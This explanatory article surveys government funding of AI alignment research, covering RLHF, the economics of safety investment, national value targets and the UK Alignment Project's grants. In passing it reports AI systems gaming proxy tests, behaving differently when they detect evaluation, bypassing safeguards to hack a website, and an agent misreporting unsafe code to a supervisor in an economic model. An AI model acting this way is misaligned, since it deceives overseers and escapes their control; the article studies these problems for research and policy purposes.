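# Government programmes for aligning large AI models with human values

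## What value alignment is and why governments pay for research on it

Value alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to make a system's behaviour fit a stated set of human values. Since 2023, several national governments have begun to fund it. They are worried about large models, which are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text or other data and that people can use for many different tasks. The model behind a chatbot is a familiar example.

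"Alignment" is a wider term than "value alignment" and means making an AI system reliably do what people intend, without harmful side effects. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology defined it similarly in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, as steering advanced systems so that they reliably act "as we intend them to". It didn't specify who "we" are. If a developer wants a hospital chatbot to give a diagnosis to the family before the patient hears it, a chatbot that reliably does so follows its developer's intention. Whether it behaves well depends on what one thinks patients and families owe each other, and people disagree about that within and between countries.

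In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel separates the technical question of how to build a system that dependably follows a target from the normative question of which target it ought to follow. He lists six candidate targets (instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values), which easily conflict in practice. For example, a man who is trying to give up gambling might ask a chatbot for betting tips. His instruction is to supply the tips, and his past behaviour shows a preference for betting, but it is in his interest not to bet, and he would probably prefer not to on reflection. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could still endorse, rather than trying to discover the true morality and program it in.

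When governments write a funding call for alignment research, they face the questions of how to align models and what standard to align them to. *Humanistic Considerations in Value Alignment for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Models*, a Chinese article from 2024, raises both questions after noting that countries are "beginning to explore technical pathways for value alignment". It criticises current approaches for treating alignment as a control problem for engineers and leaving out the humanities. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, a Chinese survey of the field, adds the question of how to evaluate whether a model has met the standard.

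The most common alignment method makes it harder than it might seem for a government to fund the method first and debate which values to align models with later.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

After its initial training, a language model predicts the next word of a text, which is a different task from answering a question helpfully and truthfully. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the three-step procedure OpenAI used to train GPT-3 for the second task, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

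In the first step, contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model further on these examples. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 requests for this step and 40 contractors for all the labelling.

In the second, the contractors stop writing and start judging. They see several answers to the same request and rank them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From the pairs the developer fits a reward model, a second network that reads an answer and returns a single number, its score. The formula that connects scores to human choices is

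P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With equal scores the formula gives 50%. If a leads by one point, it gives about 73%, and with a lead of three points about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that the contractors really made. One could skip all this and simply train on the winning answers, but *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on a variant of the method, points out that a reward model gets more out of the same comparisons, because it carries the preference over to texts that nobody has compared.

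The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of the probabilities. A reward model of this kind therefore learns which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good enough.

In the third step, the main model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the main model towards answers that score well. The step is cheap because nobody has to be paid to read these answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 requests in this step, with no human labels.

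In 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had been given further training to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, people preferred the one with further training about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the request, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. The model did not do significantly better on tests for social bias, and its performance dropped on some standard language benchmarks, though mixing some of the original training back in recovered much of the loss.

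Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to broader "human values". The prompts were mostly in English. The people who compare a model's outputs therefore bring a standard into it, even if no one ever wrote that standard down, so a ministry that funds RLHF cannot entirely avoid the normative question.

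The method has another weakness, and it gets worse as models improve. Everything rests on people being able to tell the better answer from the worse one. Most people can do that for two summaries of a news article. Very few can do it for two long computer programs, and perhaps no one can in the ten minutes that a labelling job allows. The contractor then picks the answer that looks right, the reward model learns to score what looks right, and the main model trains towards that. An economist at the Bank for International Settlements, Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, uses the term "proxy score" for a measured success of this sort, and gives the example of a coding agent that passes its tests without delivering the software its owner wanted. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself, with access to other software.)

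Developers have responded partly by using AI to check AI. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, warn that this shifts the difficulty, because human operators may struggle to verify the AI's checks. They also list "evaluation awareness" as a current obstacle, since a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it. Research on supervising AI at tasks too hard for people to check directly is called scalable oversight, and its techniques are much less settled than RLHF.

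### The case for public money

A new way of supervising AI systems is mostly an idea, so once it is published, every developer can use it, including those who paid nothing. Economists expect private firms to do too little of this kind of work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the point to AI safety, where the costs are fixed and come early and the benefits spill over to competitors. These are the usual reasons for public research grants. The argument applies to exploratory work, such as systems that are safe by design or that come with a mathematical proof of some property, where a result may be years away or may never come. Trout does not extend it to all safety research, and firms refine RLHF extensively on their own initiative.

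If a model injures someone who is neither its developer nor its customer, the harm may hardly show in the developer's accounts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a typical market failure and adds that incentives are weakest where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In Pinter's formal model of this idea, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which divert part of it to raising a proxy score. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the higher the probability of a common loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. An investor who buys more capacity treats that probability as fixed, because one firm barely changes it. Since every investor does this, the economy ends up with more AI capacity than would be best for people.

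That proves little more than that the mechanism can work. A numerical example with two industries in the same paper gives the opposite result, with too little capacity in one of them. To estimate the size of the effect, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied rather little diversion. His result on verification is more useful to a finance ministry. If all firms spend more on verifying their agents and change nothing else, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the gain disappears. Moving money from new capacity to verification works better.

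*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a large AI model and several competing firms build products on it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. Competition pushes the agencies to invest in safety, even beyond the level that would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals. The provider's safety work benefits all the agencies, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. Tsoy considers only everyday errors and excludes catastrophes.

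Trout thinks the market handles common product failures fairly well, because companies lose customers when their chatbots invent facts and can win them by fixing the problem. Companies get no such signal about a rare disaster until it happens. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. None of this measures a shortfall in research. Researchers have a stake in whether a field of research gets more attention, and a company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere. But all the evidence points towards neglect, which is consistent with the theory.

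*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rank areas of research on AI reliability and security. It counted an area as tractable if $10 million over two years, a small amount by the standards of government grants, would bring substantial improvement. The survey's report also identifies very important areas where that sum would not be enough, and suggests that only large, long-term investments of the kind governments usually make could close those gaps.

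Governments also pay for this research because they need people who can judge a developer's claims independently when they write rules for large models, buy them for hospitals or respond to damage one has caused. In Britain this is the job of the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, which tests the most powerful models before release. *Budget Bytes* (2026), published by the technology trade association techUK, which had lobbied for a larger AISI budget, calls the institute "a genuine source of technical expertise and influence". The need for independent judgement favours research inside government more than grants to universities, because a ministry learns from a professor's research only if it employs somebody who can understand the results.

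Ministers tend to stress a more commercial motive. The British government announced its Alignment Project, an international grant fund, in July 2025. Its announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, presented lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and alignment research as a way to remove it. In the same announcement, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "urgent and under-resourced" and spoke of systems that people could not control. The two motives can conflict, because research that shows a popular product to be unsafe serves Irving's purpose but slows adoption, at least for a while.

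### The case for leaving it to the companies

AI companies have the models, the computing power and most of the people who know how to use them. OpenAI, rather than a public programme, applied RLHF to GPT-3. Academics who study alignment on small models cannot be sure that their findings hold for much larger ones, and they can examine the largest models only as closely as the owners permit. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, reports that the UK has accepted that it cannot compete with the big technology firms on cash and computing power, and has funded university laboratories for that reason. The Alignment Project relies on Amazon's cloud business for computing credits and on OpenAI for £5.6 million.

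Governments may also pay for work that would have happened anyway. If Trout is right about product failures, a grant to make chatbots more truthful subsidises work that competition already rewards. A lack of research may not be the problem, either. Casper and colleagues want more public and private investment, but they observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. That could be a reason to prefer binding rules to grants, or compulsory insurance against catastrophic accidents, which Trout proposes.

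"The hardest problems won't be solved by any one organisation working in isolation," said Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. She wanted independent teams to test different assumptions. OpenAI had just given money to the project, so her endorsement carries limited weight. Still, it makes sense to divide the work between companies and governments. Public money is a poor substitute for a company's engineering on its own current models. It makes more sense for theory, which needs few chips, for speculative research from which no single firm would profit, and for checks on the companies themselves.

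### From 2023 to the incidents of 2026

Governments began with rules and testing, and funded research later. China issued interim measures for generative AI services in July 2023. That October, a US presidential order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that this requirement ended with the change of administration. In November 2023 the UK held the first international AI safety summit and founded its AI Safety Institute. In April 2025 Singapore convened researchers from several countries to agree on priorities, and by February 2026 the Alignment Project, then seven months old, had about £27 million to give out.

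In 2026 the problem began to affect organisations outside the laboratory. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, and Pinter cites the attack as an example of one firm's agents imposing costs on other firms. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an agency report in The Straits Times. The report also mentions incidents with models from Anthropic, another leading developer, and says that together these incidents put pressure on governments to act.

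Britain responded to that pressure in its October 2026 budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but gave no separate figure for alignment. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), another £40 million will set up a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents. This is the new spending most clearly prompted by the earlier incidents, and it pays for investigating agents after they have gone wrong. The incidents made alignment urgent for the Treasury, but they cannot explain why Britain started to fund alignment research, because the Alignment Project dates from July 2025.

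## Whose values: the targets governments set

The British call for alignment research doesn't specify any values. *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI's guide for applicants to the Alignment Project, sets two problems: how to stop a system whose attempted actions would "pose risks to our collective security", and how to build systems that never attempt such actions. A researcher could stop such actions without giving the model any values, for instance with a monitor that blocks dangerous commands before they run. The government's general description of alignment, making systems act "as we intend them to", doesn't specify any values either. Britain's target is therefore human intent and the prevention of security risks. This covers a model that breaks into a computer network, but not what a chatbot should tell a teenager about religion.

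China's interim measures of July 2023, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, require everyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the core socialist values", which the Communist Party listed in 2012 as prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Most governments would accept most of these values, so the list alone gives developers little guidance. The same paragraph then sets out much more specific bans. A service must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The bans also cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful falsehoods. The next paragraph requires providers to prevent discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health, starting with the design of the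 algorithm and the choice of training data. The bans are a better guide than the list to what a value such as "harmony" requires of a chatbot, and the official tests and value datasets that came later are more useful still.

The United States has a target only for the AI models its federal government buys. President Trump set it in July 2025 with an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). The order objects to "ideological biases or social agendas" in AI models and names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most destructive of these. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that the order also calls on the government to hesitate to regulate models "in the private marketplace".

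In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget gave agencies their instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which contains two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives DEI as its example of a dogma, but the budget office's version of the principle gives none. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A conservative or socialist persona is therefore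 acceptable if the supplier discloses it, and the rule does not seem to cover a slant that a model picked up unintentionally from its training text.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a contract clause in May that covers both intended and unintended bias. Suppliers to the department promise that, by default, a system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". They must test for bias and correct it at their own expense, and the department can withhold payment if they don't. The clause also requires factual accuracy, which can conflict with the duty to avoid bias. For example, a truthful model will systematically disfavour the viewpoint that the Moon landings were staged. The clause has no rule for deciding which duty takes priority.

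The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many federal agencies, has since moved away from this wording. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued a clause on 28 September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking still to follow. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments, and requires contractors only to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models put accuracy and objectivity first. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content".

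The principles still apply, but with less force in this agency's contracts. The executive order still binds agencies, and the budget office's memorandum remains in effect until December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, said the GSA's changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worried in the same article that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

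The European Union's AI Act of 2024 builds on rights that were already law. Its first article sets the aim of "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights", including the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm from such models to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An explanatory passage lists examples, including help with biological weapons, cyber attacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation, and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The European target thus covers most of the British one. Fundamental rights also conflict, as free expression and privacy do when a chatbot answers a question about a politician's illness. But European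 courts have weighed those two rights against each other for decades, which gives a developer more guidance than a bare list of values would.

Of these texts, only the British one is a call for research. China's measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The EU exempts models built solely for scientific research. The Department of Energy is for now not applying the policy to the contracts under which outside organisations run its national laboratories, because of the "complexities" of applying it to research and development. In China, the EU and the US, official value targets mostly affect researchers when they, or the companies that use their results, have something to release or sell.

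### Why the algorithm cannot choose

A government could hire a representative sample of citizens to compare a model's answers, and use RLHF to infer what they value, instead of writing a list of values itself. But citizens disagree, and a standard reward model reduces their disagreement to one score per answer.

Take the hospital chatbot again. Staff ask it how to handle a diagnosis of advanced cancer, and it can give one of three answers:

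- A: tell the family first.
- B: ask the patient how much she wants to know.
- C: tell the patient everything at once.

Suppose that 60% of the raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. If the developer collects equal numbers of all three comparisons, each answer wins the following share of its contests:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
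| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals. The reward model nevertheless puts B first. Under the formula from the previous section, the scores r that best fit the raters' choices meet one condition for each answer i, which follows from setting the derivative of the log-probability to zero:

Σⱼ σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σⱼ p(i, j)

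Here p(i, j) is the share of raters who chose i over j, and the sums run over the other two answers. The model's predicted wins for each answer must add up to its actual wins. The left side is larger for an answer with a higher score, so ranking the answers by score must give the same order as the last column of the table. Solving the equations puts B about 0.3 points above A, and A about 1.2 points above C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, but only 40% did. In the third step of RLHF, the developer trains the chatbot towards B.

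B may well be the better answer. No rater ranks it last, whereas 40% rank A last, and a good mediator might recommend B for that reason. But majority rule would have chosen A, and nobody in this process decided against using it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's data, such as a rater's religion or the instructions the rater was given. When there is hidden context, the standard method ranks answers by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives each option points for its place on every ballot. With two points for first place and one for second, the average points per rater in the hospital example are 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4.

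The Borda count has well-known peculiarities, and RLHF inherits them. Without answer C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 60 to 40. Whether A or B wins therefore depends on whether C is included, which is usually up to the developer. Raters can also manipulate the result. If the 60% who prefer A pretend to like B least, B's sum falls to 0.8 while A's stays at 1.2, so A comes first. A ministry that published its method and used the results to set national policy would have to expect organised groups to do this.

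Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, learning a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. A, which people either love or hate, would then have a wide spread, and B a narrow one. They tried this on a public set of chatbot comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they ranked answers by the low end of the spread, harmful answers ranked first less often. The spread makes the disagreement visible, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it, and using the low end in effect gives a veto to whoever objects most. No cleverer formula will remove the problem, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once.

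### One set of values, several, or only intent

If there is a single official set of values, citizens can look up who adopted it and companies can find out what they have to comply with. Neither is possible with the unwritten standards of forty contractors. A state that already restricts what newspapers may print will also see no reason to exempt chatbots.

Two Chinese scholars, Sun and Wang (2026), argue in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* that moral practice differs between countries and ethnic groups, so pursuing uniform values can only lead to "value hegemony". Their example of developers encoding values too crudely is the image generator in Google's Gemini, which refused to produce pictures of white people even when users explicitly asked for them. They do not apply the argument to China's own measures. The American executive order criticises a very similar failure, in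 which a model changed the race or sex of historical figures, but attributes it to the developers choosing the wrong values.

A government's chosen values also change when its officials do. The American order singles out one political side's ideology, and another president could target the other's. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told FedScoop that even the pared-back GSA clause leaves an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor". Different countries' targets can also conflict, so a company that sells a model in China, the European Union and the United States may end up maintaining three versions. The Office of Management and Budget suggests that agencies ask suppliers about any changes they made to satisfy another government's regulations, and the GSA's clause requires suppliers to disclose such changes.

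A company that has to accommodate different sets of values anyway might as well design its models to do so. Researchers at Microsoft are studying how to align models with "diverse and evolving human values across different cultural contexts". Their publications include methods for steering one model towards different sets of values and tests of which values a model already has. The American principles allow a little of this, since they permit a partisan answer when the user requests one. American defence research programmes have also funded models that match the traits of particular decision-makers.

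The plural approach fits the hospital example quite well, because families differ about bad news. But someone still has to choose the setting. If the patient wants one and her son wants another, offering both does not help the hospital. The menu also needs limits, since some people's sincere values include cruelty to outsiders, and those limits are again a single set of values for everyone, though a shorter one. Steering can also make models less safe. *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, a 2025 paper from the Microsoft project, found that models trained to express particular values were more prone to harmful behaviour than the same models without that training, because they wrote in accordance with those values.

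The British approach targets the operator's intent rather than a list of values. People with very different values can agree that an AI agent should not break out of its test environment, and a Chinese ministry has as much reason to want this as a British one. Intent is therefore a sensible target for research that crosses borders. The results are also useful to people the funder dislikes, because a method that makes a model reliably obey its operator works just as well when the operator is a censor.

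A target based on intent also leaves open whose intentions count. An AI agent that reads staff's private messages on an employer's orders is doing what the employer intended, and the harm is too small to threaten collective security. Britain has to rely on ordinary law for such cases. This is reasonable when a person gives the order and a court can hold that person responsible. It works less well when a chatbot gives millions of people advice that is legal but one-sided.

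### Values as a control problem

Sun and Wang think the mistake comes before the choice between these targets. They describe value alignment as a calibration method built on cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, and think it misleads people into assuming that only humans can be moral subjects. In their view, it also leads people to treat the technology as a neutral tool waiting for values, although the training data and design already carry the culture and prejudices of the people who made them, and to expect control over systems whose decisions alignment practitioners cannot explain.

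Their technical argument is that a reward function, the score that reinforcement learning maximises, can adjust a model's answers towards a goal somebody has already set but cannot produce a new understanding of what is valuable. The hospital example partly supports this, because the reward model reduces each answer to a number and so loses the most important fact about A, that it divides people. Sun and Wang also point to a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained an apparently well-aligned model further on a narrow coding task and it began to misbehave in unrelated areas. They rightly take this as a sign that alignment is fragile, but the researchers discovered it with ordinary technical methods, so it is a weak reason to want less technical research.

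The article's most original claim is that people can end up adapting their values to a model, which Sun and Wang call "reverse value alignment". In their account, a model first passes its tests by deception. People then come to depend on it and phrase their questions, and eventually their thoughts, in ways that suit the machine. In the end they favour whatever can be computed and neglect the rest. This is plausible, and rewording a request several times to get a usable answer is a mild version of it. For the later stages, though, Sun and Wang rely on Hegel's dialectic of master and slave and on philosophers of technology, and do not measure any change in people's values.

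*Humanistic Considerations in Value Alignment for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Models* warns that technocratic control could create new ethical risks and even hasten the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. It recommends a symbiotic relationship between humans and machines. Sun and Wang concede that present systems are at most "quasi-subjects", but they likewise want people to treat AI, at least conceptually, as a second subject alongside themselves. The hospital could not use either proposal to decide whom to tell.

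Sun and Wang's practical proposals are surprisingly close to those of the engineers. They want adversarial tests of whether a person and an AI system keep the same intentions, both when they cooperate and when their aims conflict. They also want limits on each model's parameters, computing power and data, and a decay function that would gradually wear the model out. A government could fund work on any of these, and the tests of shared intentions would fit in a British grant application.

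Engineers have good reason to prefer the narrow target, because they can define failure in advance. A tester can put an agent in a sealed copy of a network, forbid it to leave, and count its attempts. A low count may only mean that the model detected the test, but everyone agrees on what was counted. Neutrality is harder to test. An American agency can send a model pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, but someone has to choose the pairs and decide what counts as equal treatment. It is hard to know how to even start testing for "harmony".

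The advantage holds for agents that attack computer networks, where people can recognise the failure without a theory of justice, but not for the hospital chatbot, which has to give some answer about the diagnosis. If neither the state nor the hospital says which answer is right, the developer and its raters will decide.

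## Open grant competitions: the UK Alignment Project

In an open grant competition, a funder publishes the problems it wants solved, researchers send in proposals, and reviewers choose which to fund. The funder doesn't need to know in advance who the best people are. That suits alignment, a young field in which a useful idea may well come from an economist or a mathematician who has never worked on AI.

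AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The UK government listed its first backers as the Canadian AI Safety Institute; the Canadian research institute CIFAR; two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA); private and philanthropic funds such as Schmidt Sciences; and two companies, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight the year before. The Alignment Project started with about $20 million, but its grants could run for up to two years.

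### The call and the rules

UK AISI sorted its research questions by discipline so that an economist, for example, could read only the economics questions. When it published the list, it said it had deliberately picked areas that it thought other AI safety researchers underrated. It also acknowledged that many of the questions were about scalable oversight because its own teams and their collaborators worked on that.

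The questions are specific. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks for mathematical guarantees for scalable oversight methods, and for proofs that some of them cannot work. AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks how to correct for supervisors' limited attention, biases and "moral blind spots". One question in AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* starts from a 2015 result that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker might do does best by paying the worker a fixed share of output. The proof assumes that the worker can't severely harm the employer, for example through sabotage. An AI agent might, so AISI asks what arrangement is best when sabotage is possible and every precaution against it also makes the agent less useful.

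In the first application, applicants had 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for what they would deliver and when, and 200 for the budget. Universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world could apply if they passed legal and financial checks. PhD students could not lead a project unless their university employed them. Researchers without an employer could apply, and AISI offered to look for an organisation to manage the grant for them.

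UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets five criteria for this stage:

- relevance to the fund's objectives
- feasibility within the proposed time and budget
- innovation that goes beyond small improvements to existing work
- actionability, meaning clear outputs and a route by which somebody will use them
- a team and budget likely to deliver

A proposal had to pass all five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). This requirement disadvantages exploratory work, which has the best claim to public money. A mathematician with a really new approach often can't tell whether it will succeed, which counts against feasibility, and may have no user in mind, which counts against actionability. AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between quick and distant benefits. It later funded a fair amount of theory,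 so the reviewers can't have applied the criteria very strictly.

None of the five criteria covers whether the research would happen without the grant. For its earlier Challenge Fund, a smaller competition that opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000, AISI did ask for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Alignment Project's closest equivalent was a 200-word budget statement in which applicants had to justify their need for assistance. This does little to prevent the project from paying for work that a university or company would have done anyway.

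AISI researchers, whom the rules call research sponsors, judged the quality of the first applications. Each shortlisted team then got its own sponsor, who spent three or four weeks helping to improve the research plan, methods and budget. AISI kept sponsors off the final panel because a sponsor who has helped to write a proposal will probably want it to win. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals in depth.

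### From 800 applications to 60 grants

UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, three months after its original date for decisions. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The successful projects come from eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology.

| Stage | Proposals | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
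|---|---|---|---|
| First application | more than 800 | – | – |
| Shortlist | 101 | under 13% | under 13% |
| Grant | 60 | 59% | under 7.5% |

The first stage eliminated about seven of every eight proposals, and most of the shortlisted teams then got a grant. AISI's researchers therefore had more influence on the outcome than the independent panel, which saw only the 101 proposals they had let through. The timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply*, written before AISI knew how many people would apply, allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist. At the full 1,200 words each, 800 applications would total nearly a million words. Applicants rejected at this stage received no individual feedback.

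By February, new funders including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute had increased the total from £15 million to £27 million, an average of £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. At that average, the original £15 million would have funded only about 33 projects, so the additional money probably explains the high success rate at the second stage.

Grants averaged about £450,000 but ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Twenty-five grants of £1 million and 35 of £50,000 would cost almost the same as 60 grants of £450,000, but would support a very different kind of research. The smallest grant might pay one researcher for part of a year, and the largest might pay a small team for two years. The total is also uncertain. In February the department described the £27 million as money that "will now be made available through the fund", while UK AISI's *The Alignment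 Project*, as it stood on 13 August 2026, described it as already awarded to "over 60 projects". It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes the £5 million in computing credits that Amazon offered at the launch. If it does, the average in cash is closer to £370,000.

### What grantees receive

Researchers can use the credits to run Amazon's computers for free, and can request dedicated hardware if an experiment needs it for security or safety. This lets academics study larger models than they could otherwise afford, but they still depend on AI companies for access to the newest ones.

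Each project can also have a research sponsor at AISI, typically with a monthly call. For a newcomer to the field, this may be as useful as the credits. An economist, for example, can easily spend a year on a model of AI behaviour that an alignment researcher would quickly recognise as unrealistic.

Companies can receive venture capital. Unlike a grant funder, the investor takes a share of the company and hopes to sell it later at a profit. This may suit a firm that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, but it would not suit a team trying to prove that some method of supervision is impossible, since nobody can sell the proof.

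Grantees receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones, so a university has to pay salaries first. AISI recommended project lengths of four to six months for projects it funds directly, and six to 24 months for the fund in general. Four months is very short for research and barely enough to hire somebody. Applicants pointed this out at an information session, and AISI agreed to let them include recruitment time in their plans.

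### Three of the funded projects

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. An ordinary language model learns from web text in which facts, opinions, advertising and lies look much the same. LawZero wants to keep track of where each piece of text came from and how far to trust it. If a builder's brochure calls a bridge safe, the model should learn only that the builder called it safe. LawZero hopes this will also stop the model from picking up bad habits from the people who wrote the text.

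The second part of the design splits the system into a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue its own goals, as possible, because a checker without goals has no reason to deceive. Whether people can follow the reasoning is an open question. The two components might come to use some words in ways that an English speaker would misread. The proposer might also learn what convinces the checker instead of what is true.

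Economists have studied problems of this last kind for decades. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are applying two branches of economics, mechanism design and information design, to AI. Mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players do what the designer wants. In an auction where the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, for instance, nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. Information design means deciding who should learn what.

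A standard model of persuasion, which AISI's economics questions cite, shows how this bears on supervising AI. Suppose that a coding agent writes programs, 20% of which are safe, and that a supervisor approves a program only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The agent wants approval for all of them. It reports every safe program as safe, and also a fraction q of the unsafe ones. The supervisor knows q, and works out the chance that a program with a good report really is safe:

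P(safe | good report) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q)

This comes to exactly 50% when q is 0.25. The agent then lies about a quarter of its unsafe programs and gets 40% of all its programs approved. Half of those are unsafe, even though the supervisor has made no mistake. If the supervisor requires 90% instead, the agent can lie about only 3% or so of the unsafe programs, and one approved program in ten is unsafe. The stricter rule makes the agent more honest without changing its goals. Real supervisors don't know q, which is a large part of the difficulty.

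Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues plan to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs that creates. They will also study "memory design". Developers can build an AI system to forget a case on request, which a human inspector can't do. An AI monitor that forgets after each case would find it harder to strike a bargain with the agent it is monitoring, but it would also miss patterns across cases. AISI sorted its published questions by discipline, which should help attract applicants like these two economists, whose earlier papers the questions cited.

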